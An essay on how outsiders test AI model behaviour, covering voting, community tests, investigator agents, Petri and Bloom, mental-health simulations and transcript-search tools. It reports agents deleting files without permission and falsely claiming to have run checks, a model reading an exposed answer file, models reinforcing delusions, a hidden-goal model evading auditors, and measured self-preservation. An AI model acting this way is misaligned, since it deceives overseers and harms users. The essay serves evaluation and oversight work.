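Safety is even harder to measure with votes. Someone who asks for help with a fraud will probably prefer the model that helps, and someone with a delusion may prefer the model that agrees with him. In both cases, some of the people harmed have no vote. Voters also can't judge behavior they don't see. When Arena examined 90,000 sessions in which agents carried out tasks for users, it found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A user who saw only a confident final message might well have voted for it.

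### Writing down what a good answer contains

The third method is community-written tests, in which people write down what they expect from a model's reply. Weval is an open-source platform for this from the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI. A contributor writes a question and lists what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. This requires knowledge of the subject but no programming.

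A housing adviser who wants chatbots to be fair to tenants could write a message from a tenant whose landlord changed the locks while the rent was overdue, then list four requirements for the reply. It should say that the lockout may be illegal, ask where the tenant lives or explain that the law depends on it, mention free legal help, and not tell the tenant to break in.

The platform sends the message to many models, and AI judges decide how fully each reply meets each requirement. For example, a reply that fully meets three of the four requirements but only hints at free legal help gets half a point for the hint, so it scores 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Models don't give the same reply every time, so careful testers send the message more than once and average the scores. They can also reword the message or change the model's background instructions. Once the test is written, anyone can run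 it on new models without the adviser's help.

Contributors have used Weval for subjects that standard tests tend to neglect, including India's Right to Information Act, maternity benefits in the state of Uttar Pradesh, and farming advice. The scores show which of the listed points each model covered, so their value depends on the quality of the list. If the housing adviser has misunderstood the law, a model that gets it right will lose marks. Publishing the requirements lets another adviser spot the mistake, which is harder when a score is based on thousands of unexplained votes.

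Testing a simple expectation can reveal large differences between models. BullshitBench, a test that Arena described in March 2026, uses questions based on nonsense to check whether a model objects or answers as if they made sense. Across more than 80 models, the share of questions that drew a clear objection ranged from 2% to 91%. Most people would agree that a model should object to nonsense, but expectations about abortion or immigration would be far more contentious. Tests on those subjects need either authors from several sides or a label stating whose expectations they contain.

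### How the methods compare

| | Whose judgement it reflects | Whether others can repeat it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming event | People who were invited or could attend | Single failures, if the same version is still available | Fix the published examples and leave the underlying fault |
| Crowd voting | Visitors to the site, on questions they chose | The calculation, from whatever votes the operators release | Test many versions and tune the model to voters' tastes |
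| Community-written test | The authors of the questions and requirements | The whole test | Train the model on the published questions |

None of these methods is representative by default. Arena has far more participants than any red-teaming event, but its 82 million votes come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots, so they don't show what everyone else thinks. An event for 50 carefully chosen people may better reflect the views of the group it is meant to serve. Organisers can also recruit a balanced panel to write or review tests, though this costs more than accepting tests from volunteers.

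Written tests are the easiest to repeat but also the easiest to cheat, because developers can train their models on the questions in advance, which they can't do with questions visitors have yet to ask. Keeping some questions secret helps, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them. The public also has to trust Arena's rankings, because Arena publishes the code for them but only a fraction of its data.

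The methods are more useful in combination. A red-teaming event can find a fault that nobody had thought to look for, and its participants can then write a test for it to run on every later model. For instance, testers in Jakarta who noticed an insult could write 50 questions in Indonesian to check for it, with requirements that Indonesian speakers had agreed on. Voting could not replace either step, since most of Arena's visitors will never ask a question that prompts the insult.

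## AI agents that test other models

A written test covers only the situations its writers thought of. The housing adviser's question, for example, doesn't test how a chatbot treats a tenant who mentions the lockout in passing after forty messages about her divorce. AI models can generate thousands of conversations like that, and several groups now leave this part of testing to the models.

### From a description to a score

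Most of these tools follow the procedure that Kirgis and colleagues used in their delusion study, but also automate the step of inventing test situations. A person still describes a behaviour in ordinary words, for example "tells the user to stop taking prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor". An AI model then invents situations that might bring it out, such as a man who feels well again after a year on antidepressants, and plays the user in each one. An AI judge scores the transcripts, and the tester reports how many scored above some threshold.

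*Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that testing behaviour differs from testing ability. A maths question has a correct answer, but a behaviour is usually a proxy for some wider tendency or feared harm. In the medicine example, the harm is that people stop their treatment. A chatbot could cause this without ever advising them to stop, by sympathising warmly with every complaint about side effects, and a judge with a narrow rubric would find nothing wrong.

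Finding the right situations is the hard part, because a well-trained model may show the behaviour only once in thousands of replies.

### How investigator agents learn to search

Transluce's answer is to train a model specifically for the search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from a target, such as a false statement, and look for prompts that make another model produce it. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so trying them all is hopeless. They treat the search as a problem in probability:

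P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | prompt) × P(prompt)

The left side is the chance that a particular prompt led to the behaviour. The first term on the right is higher for prompts that tend to produce the behaviour, and the second is higher for prompts that someone might plausibly write. Solving this separately for each behaviour would be slow, so the researchers train the investigator on many randomly chosen target behaviours. It can then propose prompts for a new target straight away.

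The investigator's training has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of prompts and replies to produce the prompt when given the reply. Direct preference optimisation then takes two of the investigator's own prompts and adjusts the investigator towards the one that makes the target reply more likely. The training also aims for variety, since an investigator that had learned a single strategy would keep reporting the same fault.

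Later work at Transluce used criteria written in plain language instead of exact target replies. A summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes agents that learn by trial and error to write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Realism matters because an agent rewarded only for getting a reply that meets the criteria could write "repeat after me: stop taking your tablets".

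Trial and error works badly when the behaviour is rare because, as Schwettmann explains, the agent hardly ever gets a reward. If its best prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, almost every attempt scores zero, and the scores don't show which prompts came close.

### A lower bound on rare behaviour

Transluce addresses this with another model, the proposal model, which writes replies that show the behaviour. The researchers can then calculate how likely the tested model was to write those replies itself. This likelihood may be tiny, but it rises as the prompts improve, so the agent can learn from it.

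The same calculation yields a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. The standard bound of this kind, for a prompt x, is:

log P(x) ≥ average, over replies y written by Q, of [log J(y) + log M(y | x) − log Q(y | x)]

P(x) is the rate at which the tested model shows the behaviour when given x. J(y) is the judge's score for a reply y, from 0 to 1. M(y | x) is the probability that the tested model writes y when given x, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the proposal model does.

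P(x) is the average of J over the tested model's replies. This equals the average of J × M / Q over the proposal model's replies, because dividing by Q cancels out the proposal model's tendency to produce bad replies. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), and applying this to the second average gives the bound.

Suppose the tested model has only two ways of telling someone to stop taking their medicine, with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the true rate is 0.001, or 10 in 10,000. The proposal model writes each reply half the time, and the judge gives both a full score of 1. M / Q, the tested model's probability divided by the proposal model's, is 0.0016 for the first reply and 0.0004 for the second. Averaging the logs of these ratios and converting back gives a bound of 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000. If the proposal model had written the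 replies in the same 80-to-20 proportion as the tested model, the bound would have been exactly 10 in 10,000.

Finding a single case by sampling the tested model directly would take about 1,000 replies. Calculating the bound takes far fewer, but the tester must be able to get the probability that the tested model assigns to a reply it didn't write. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, but a commercial API may not allow it.

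So far this concerns one prompt. To see why a search over prompts also gives a lower bound, imagine that only two realistic prompts can produce the advice:

| Prompt | True rate per 10,000 replies | Bound per 10,000 | Share of users who send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I feel better. Can I stop my tablets?" | 10 | 8 | 99% |
| B: a long message saying the tablets have erased the user's personality | 200 | 150 | 1% |

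A search that finds only A reports 8, though a worse prompt exists. A search that finds B reports 150, which is still below B's true 200. Missing a prompt can only make the reported figure too low, so however poor the search, the worst realistic prompt is at least as bad as the figure it reports. (This assumes that the judge is right. A judge that counts harmless replies as harmful can push the figure above the true rate.)

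Across all users, the advice appears less often than it does for the worst prompt. With the shares in the table, the overall rate is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 11.9 replies per 10,000. A tester who found only B and knew that 1% of users send it could conclude that the overall rate is at least 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 per 10,000. Without the shares, which developers have but outsiders generally don't, she could conclude only that the rate is above zero.

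### What the searches turn up

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to compile a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected model behaviour. They note that as models have improved, such behaviour has become harder to find and often comes to light only after many people are using the model. The searches can therefore find some behaviour that users would otherwise have to discover themselves. The size of the catalogue is a poor measure of how bad the models are, though, because a pattern may be merely odd, or so rare that no user will ever encounter it.

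An agent's failure to find problems in a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a test in which an investigator agent examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Under realistic conditions, the agent identified the goal in only 13% of its attempts, and it tended to stick with its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, so even with more computing, the agents missed the goal more than half the time.

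### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has released two open-source tools that need no specially trained investigator. One of them, Petri, launched in October 2025, is useful for exploring when the tester doesn't yet know what is wrong. The tester writes scenarios, and an "auditor" model acts them out with the tested model, playing users and supplying the results of any tools. A judge then scores each transcript on many behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

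Bloom measures one behaviour in depth. Anthropic describes four stages:

1. An agent reads the tester's description, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to measure and why.
2. Another agent invents scenarios, specifying the situation, the user and any tools.
3. An agent plays the user and the tools while the tested model responds.
4. A judge scores every transcript from 0 to 10, and a further judge reviews the whole set.

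Bloom generates new scenarios on each run, so developers can't easily train a model on them in advance. To keep results comparable, it stores the description, examples and settings in a file called a seed, and Anthropic asks people to cite the seed with any Bloom score.

In one demonstration, Anthropic used Bloom to test models for delusional sycophancy, running 100 conversations per model and counting a score of 7 or more as a case. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the conversations were built to provoke the behaviour, the 88% doesn't mean that Gemini flattered most deluded users. In a separate test of whether models favour themselves, Anthropic found that changing settings such as the number of examples altered the scores but largely preserved the ranking. This suggests that Bloom is better suited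 to comparing models than to measuring how common a fault is.

The demonstration had an obvious conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.1 invented the scenarios, played the users and judged the results, and Claude models did best overall. Anthropic had picked Opus 4.1 because, on 40 transcripts, its scores were closer to those of Anthropic's own staff than ten other models' scores were. It didn't rate Claude models favorably on every measure, since it gave itself a self-preservation rate of 85%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87%. Even so, a rival developer has little reason to accept a ranking produced this way.

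Anthropic says it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company and people across the industry would see its results as credible. Meridian Labs now controls the code, but testers still have to choose models to act as auditor and judge, and the strongest candidates usually come from the companies whose models they are testing.

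Petri's third version, which came with the move, incorporates Bloom and lets testers adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. Models often detect from artificial details that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. An add-on called Dish addresses this by running the test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually don't have access to these, though its developers do.

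Neither tool is quite ready for the housing adviser. According to Meridian Labs' technical documentation page *Behaviors*, a behaviour for the combined tool consists of a description, some settings and optional example transcripts. She could write the description herself, but loading it takes a few lines of Python, and she would have to pay for the models that play the user, respond and judge the responses.

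### Transluce's mental-health evaluation

The largest public use of simulated users so far is a Transluce study, published on 31 August 2026, of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce wrote profiles for 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The variants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The study produced more than 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant, with an average of about 20 messages each.

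Testing every chatbot with the same 157 simulated users is fairer than comparing real conversations. If one chatbot's real users are more distressed than another's, its record will look worse even if it responds equally well. Simulation also lets testers provoke dangerous replies without exposing anyone in crisis to them.

AI judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined and validated these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, an American support service. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven, which are exploratory, during the work.

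Transluce checked its simulated users and judges using human labelling, automated diagnostics and information about real conversations, which outsiders don't usually have. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations themselves. Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to talk more like real ones. This addresses Liu and colleagues' worry that simulated users are too easy to deal with. But the patterns came from ChatGPT and Claude, and people may talk differently to Gemini or DeepSeek.

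### Old models, new models and requests for help with a task

The newest models did much better than those of 2024 and early 2025. Transluce found that they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and were significantly more likely to help users reach human support. Digital Trends reports that the Chinese models did worse overall: they reinforced delusions more and rarely tried to direct users to human help.

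A range of 2% to 36% is wide enough to matter to anyone choosing a chatbot for a vulnerable relative. The worse results among new models also seem avoidable with current technology, since some developers have done far better on the same 157 users.

Most of the remaining problems arose when users asked for help with a task. A model that would respond carefully to "I want to die" might still write a story about a suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user, or help write farewell notes to the family. Transluce calls the creative writing a "gray area". Axios adds that a single reply now often combines helpful and harmful content, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the material the user wanted. This is some progress, since older systems were more likely to supply the material with no such suggestion. These mixed replies also show why Transluce scored 14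 behaviours separately, because a judge giving each reply one overall mark might have let a hotline number make up for help with a farewell note.

While Schwettmann was doing the research, she came across an example outside the laboratory when a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

Two tests with dialogues designed by clinicians found weaknesses in how models respond to mental-health crises. Mpathic, a company that evaluates AI in high-risk conversations, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, tested 25 models on 718 dialogues by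 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (October 2026) reports that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but poor at directing people to help. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that in about 35% of the dialogues, the model recognised the distress but offered no useful resources.

That figure is compatible with Transluce's more favorable account of models that increasingly connect people with support, because referrals can become much more common and still be missing from a third of conversations. The studies used different models, dialogues and definitions of a referral, so their results can't be compared directly.

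### The API and the app

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to investigate how their models' behaviour differs between the API and the consumer app. Transluce concluded that, apart from banners showing users where to find help, the models are not generally safer in the app.

A banner benefits users, and a tester who uses only the API won't see it. But it appears beside the conversation and doesn't change the model's replies. A user who ignores it gets a reply that is, on the whole, no safer than the one a developer would get through the API.

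The finding applies to recent models. By 2026 the companies had withdrawn GPT-4o and its contemporaries from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and it warns that they may have behaved differently in the app. If the API made GPT-4o look worse than the version most people used, as the results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest, some of the apparent improvement from old models to new comes from how the models were accessed. That is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since ChatGPT-5 also did much better than ChatGPT-4o in the app.

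### What outsiders can check

Transluce published much more than its conclusions:

- SimMH-Chat, a dataset with the transcripts, more than a million of the judges' results, the 157 user profiles and the rubrics
- MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, designed to protect their privacy
- an interactive report that links the measurements to the data behind them
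- a template of the legal agreements with the three developers, and a disclosure of the conditions under which it did the work

Anyone who doubts a score can therefore read the conversation and decide whether the judge got it right, which takes patience but no technical skill. If they think a rubric is badly worded, they can rewrite it and have another model score the same transcripts. Running the simulated users on a new chatbot is harder, because Transluce has not yet released its evaluation tools. Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce plans to release them by the end of 2026 and hopes to adapt the approach to subjects such as eating disorders and political persuasion.

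Researchers at University College London, the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute have also made their results public. They used their SIM-VAIL framework to test nine models with 30 simulated profiles in 810 conversations. Folha de Pernambuco's *Cientistas conseguem mapear como riscos à saúde mental surgem em conversas* describes their website, where visitors can follow how mental health risks developed from one message to the next.

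SIM-VAIL also replaced a single worrying reply early in a conversation with a better one and let the conversation continue. The later exchanges became safer. This experiment would be unethical with patients. A study of real logs could show that bad replies tend to follow one another, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

### What simulated users cannot show

Tests with simulated users measure what a model says, and its effect on a real person has to be inferred. A simulated user can write that she feels calmer, but no person has become calmer. The most direct evidence about referrals comes from outside these tests. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said that people have contacted the service after learning of it from chatbots, according to UA.News. How well such referrals work is still an open question, and simulated conversations can't answer it.

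Transluce's results are also limited by the length of its conversations, which averaged about 20 messages. In tests by Moore and colleagues and by Scale AI, models gave worse replies in longer conversations. Transluce's figures may therefore overstate how well models respond to the heaviest users, who are also likely to be among the most vulnerable. The figures may understate how well models respond to everyone else, because Transluce chose so many difficult cases. Correcting either error would require knowing how common each kind of user is.

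Simulations also reproduce only the kinds of distress that someone thought to describe. Developers can get around this by reading real conversations. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for faults in millions of them, and reports that its models are roughly twice as likely to break its published rules in conversations where the user's mood deteriorates. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults, so a complaints system would not have caught them. Outsiders cannot examine ordinary use this way. Transluce has come about as close as any independent tester, but only because two companies agreed to send it the summary patterns.

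### Who chose the behaviours

Clinicians and Transluce's researchers decided what counted as a good or bad reply. Members of the public contributed only through the conversations behind the usage patterns, and nobody asked them what the test should measure.

This was sensible for much of the work. Whether agreeing with a manic person's plans makes an episode worse is a factual question that a vote wouldn't settle. Suicide-related fiction is different. A novelist may have a character who kills himself, and someone who has lost a brother may want to write about his last day. A chatbot that refused every such request would fail both of them, while one that always agreed would sometimes help a person rehearse his own death. Clinicians can estimate the second danger better than anyone else, but they have no special authority to decide how many writers a company should turn away to reduce it. A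 test built around users in crisis also can't measure how many writers are turned away.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures taken from 26 existing tests. The models' ranking changed with the choice of test, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences which chatbot ranks first, and experts in psychology have no better claim to set them than parents do.

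OpenAI gave lay users a small part in MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The experts wrote the marking criteria for 1,215 artificial conversations (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support also gave their views, but only on the non-acute conversations. OpenAI's researchers concluded that lay users' views complement professional judgement but can't replace clinical guidance.

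That division gives the public the tasks where mistakes do the least harm, which is reasonable when the question is how urgently a chatbot should tell someone to call an ambulance. But someone who has survived a crisis may remember which well-meant sentence made her close the chat. Without overruling psychiatrists, survivors and bereaved relatives could suggest behaviours to test, point out where simulated users' messages sound unrealistic, or debate borderline transcripts before anyone settles the rubric. Transluce's profiles, rubrics and transcripts are already public, so a group of bereaved families could draft a fifteenth behaviour today, though they would need a programmer and some money to test it.

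## Tools for searching transcripts and looking inside models

Anyone may read the transcripts from Transluce's mental-health study, but 50,000 are too many for a person to read in full. A random sample is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in a hundred, someone who reads fifty at random has about a 60% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

AI agents make transcripts harder to check. A single agent's transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, 200,000 tokens are as long as a 150,000-word novel, and much of the text is code and error messages. An evaluation with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 1,000 transcripts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not feasibly read every transcript from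 its own evaluations, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Publishing every transcript therefore lets people check them only if they can also search them.

### How Docent works

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Docent, Transluce's tool for searching transcripts, which ran in a web browser. The user loads a collection of transcripts, along with any scores and correct answers. A language model summarises each transcript as a series of steps, mistakes and surprises, and clicking on one opens the transcript at that point. The user can also type a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task, and a language model looks for matches in every transcript. To group the matches, Docent writes a short description of each one. A large model then proposes categories, and a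 smaller model sorts the descriptions into them.

Meng and colleagues tried this on InterCode, a set of fairly easy hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of them. When the researchers grouped the reasons it got stuck, many involved programs missing from its computer. After they installed the programs and turned on internet access, the score rose to 78%. GPT-4o still never solved 11 tasks, and four of those turned out to be broken. One required finding the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since somebody wrote the answer key.

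A score can also be too high. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task by reading the answer in a file that the test's software had accidentally exposed. Docent lets users change something and restart an agent from a saved point. Meng and colleagues used this feature to remove the answer and rerun the task ten times, and Claude failed every time.

They used the same method on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful tasks. Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after seeing an error message that mentioned a folder called "harmful_tools". When the researchers renamed the folder "tools", Claude stopped refusing. This was a single case, but anyone who had seen only the refusal would have credited the model with good behaviour that the test had prompted.

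### Turning a vague question into a count

Counting how often agents cheat requires a definition of cheating. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* describes how Docent helps users write one. The user types a rough description, and an AI assistant reads a sample of the transcripts, drafts a rubric and asks about borderline cases, such as whether an agent cheats if it comes across the solution while looking for a manual. The user answers in ordinary language, and the assistant revises the rubric until she is satisfied. An AI judge then applies the rubric to the whole collection, and a filter shows how many runs match. The user can mark verdicts she disagrees with, and the assistant will propose new wording.

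Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. Users now put their questions to a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, and these mistakes don't show in the final answer. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) therefore describes a system in which the agent sets out its work as a plan that people can inspect in a browser. Some steps of the plan select and count runs with database commands, and others give transcripts to a language model with written instructions. Depending on their settings, users may have to approve the language-model steps before they run. In a demonstration, Transluce searched 200 successful runs from a software engineering test and found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

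The language model can attach citations that link its claims to passages in a transcript. This is the most useful feature for readers with no technical training, because they can open a passage and decide whether it supports the claim. It doesn't help them find cases the model overlooked, because those have no citation.

### Why a newer model scored worse

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out complex tasks in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4% and the newer GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, both running with the same surrounding software. Someone who read only the leaderboard would have concluded that the newer model was worse at these tasks, and might have kept using the older one.

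Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Transluce reran the test and found an even larger gap of 11.4 points. It then matched each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task and had a language model explain the failure in each of the more than 100 pairs. The combined explanations showed that GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as training a model, installing large programs or cracking a password.

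Transluce checked this by counting timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. The test's instructions never mentioned a time limit.

The counts are better evidence than the explanations. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts will probably come up with a difference even if none exists, so users should treat its comparisons as ideas to test. But the 7-point lead has a weakness too, because it leaves out every task on which either model timed out. That removes many of the longest jobs, so the lead doesn't show what GPT-5.1 Codex would score with unlimited time. Rerunning the test with a longer limit, or with the limit stated in the instructions, would address that question more directly. For someone who needs a job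 finished within the hour, though, a model that runs out of time is worse.

Terminal-Bench's mid-2026 leaderboard still lists little more than each entry's agent, model, date and accuracy, with a margin of error. People who can program can go further without Docent if the underlying results are public. simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, loaded 10,947 results from 27 submissions into an ordinary database and analysed them there. A database can count timeouts if the results record them, but somebody has to think of counting them first, and the language model's reading helped with that.

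Governments have built similar tools. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program that scans thousands of transcripts for things such as refusals, failed commands or signs that a model is aware it is being tested. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scan, and then comparing a sample of the scan's results with human verdicts. CAISI's cheating detector gives each transcript to three AI reviewers. Each reviewer provides a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported the cases with an average score of at least 5.

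### How Monitor looks inside a model

Transcripts show what a model did, and Transluce's Monitor is meant to help explain why. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each token. Most people can't interpret a list of activations, so Monitor relies on plain-language descriptions of neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small version of Llama.

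To describe a neuron, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly, and a language model suggests what the passages have in common, such as "Indian cities". A second model, the simulator, uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token in a text. The more closely these predictions correlate with the real activations, the better the description. Choi and colleagues trained a small model to write such descriptions cheaply, and its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a short description may cover only one of them.

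In Monitor, the user types a prompt and sees which neurons were most active as the model answered. Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions, and the user can strengthen or suppress a group and run the prompt again. If the answer changes, the group probably influenced the original answer.

One user got Llama to count the letters in "berry" correctly by suppressing neurons associated with Indian cities and currency. He had spent some time trying to fix letter-counting errors with another method, and in a comment on Transluce's letter he compared the result to a known fix for models that wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.8. The result is weak evidence about how Llama counts letters, because the model had answered "zero" and any disturbance might have pushed it to another number. A proper test would suppress the same number of unrelated neurons to see whether that also corrected the answer. It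 would also try words such as "carrot" and "apple", since a model that now answered "two" to everything would get "berry" right. People also rarely post about the groups of neurons they suppressed without success.

None of these checks requires advanced mathematics. A careful amateur could run them if she knew they were necessary, and a good tool could suggest them automatically.

Larger collections now exist. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring and adjusting the insides of models, had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none.

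### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach is to have a model describe its own workings. Asking it directly doesn't work well, because its explanation can sound plausible but have nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give more accurate explanations.

They studied "features", patterns of activity that software has separated out from the activity of many neurons. Since a feature is a list of numbers, the researchers could put it into the model's input in place of a word and ask what kind of text activates it. They trained the model to reproduce descriptions that an automatic method had already produced, then tested it on new features. They also trained other models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B:

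| Model writing the descriptions | Match with reference descriptions (out of 100) | Accuracy on whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

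The right-hand column shows the harder test, which uses the model's whole internal state at a given word, something the training had not covered. On this test, the small model described itself much better than the larger one did. With only 0.8% of the training examples, the trained model did as well as a simpler method that used all of them and copied the description of the most similar known feature.

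Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have "privileged access" to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains the advantage more simply, as a result of architecture rather than introspection in the psychological sense, because a model already uses its own internal representations, while any other model must first learn to translate them. The close relative's near-identical scores fit this explanation. For an auditor, the name of the ability hardly matters as long as the descriptions are accurate.

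Two of the study's tasks are closer to questions the public might ask. In one, the model had to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a different prompt, for example one about Rome instead of Paris. In the other, it had to predict whether removing part of the question, such as a hint about the right answer, would change its reply. The target model again had an advantage in explaining itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a model to report the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word.

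A layperson can't check a report about a neuron without help, but she can check some other kinds of self-description. *Position* (2026) distinguishes general claims, such as "I am honest", from claims about how a model would behave differently on two similar inputs. If a chatbot claims that it would refuse one request and accept another, anyone with an account can test this by sending both.

### Who can use these tools

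In its funding appeal, Transluce reported that more than 25 organisations had used Docent. Those it named include the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, evaluators such as METR and Apollo, the investment firm Bridgewater, and Princeton University. Anthropic used Docent to help check Claude 4 before release. Transluce also mentions government evaluators and promises to give tools to "civil society", but it names no patients' group, trade union or newspaper among the users. The list is incomplete, so such groups may also use it. The neuron descriptions had more than 12,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't show who downloaded them or what they did with them.

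Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* is written for teams that build agents, train models or design benchmarks. The change from a guided browser search to a coding agent suits those teams, who already use coding agents. It is less convenient for the housing adviser, who would have to install two pieces of software and set up an API key before asking her first question.

A tool can therefore be open to everyone and usable by few of them. These are the requirements for carrying out a new audit:

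| Tool | Skill | Money | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docent | Installing and directing a coding agent | The account is free, but coding agents usually cost money | A collection of transcripts |
| Inspect Scout | Programming and designing scans | The software is free, but the AI models that read the transcripts usually aren't | Transcripts, some of them labelled by people |
| Monitor and the neuron descriptions | Choosing neurons and designing control tests | A computer that can run the model, for anyone using the public code | An open-weight model with described neurons |
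| Neuronpedia | The same, though browsing takes little skill | None for browsing | One of the models it covers |
| Models trained to describe themselves | Machine-learning engineering | Specialised chips for training | The model's weights and thousands of example explanations |

Reading someone else's audit requires much less. Transluce's Terminal-Bench collection is public, and anyone with a free account can copy it and look through the runs.

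Skill is probably the easiest of the three to supply. A support group for relatives of deluded users could ask a volunteer programmer to load its members' saved ChatGPT conversations into Docent. The group could then write the questions and judge the passages itself. But no amount of money would let it use Monitor to find out why ChatGPT had encouraged a delusion, because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

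Even with Docent, the group would have to decide whether to upload such personal conversations to Transluce's servers. Transluce doesn't generally support running Docent on users' own machines, though it invites organisations with sensitive data to ask about a separate arrangement. Inspect Scout's code is open, so the volunteer could run it on the group's own computer. But if Scout used a commercial model to read the transcripts, the conversations would still go to that model's provider.

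## How far the AI that does the checking can be trusted

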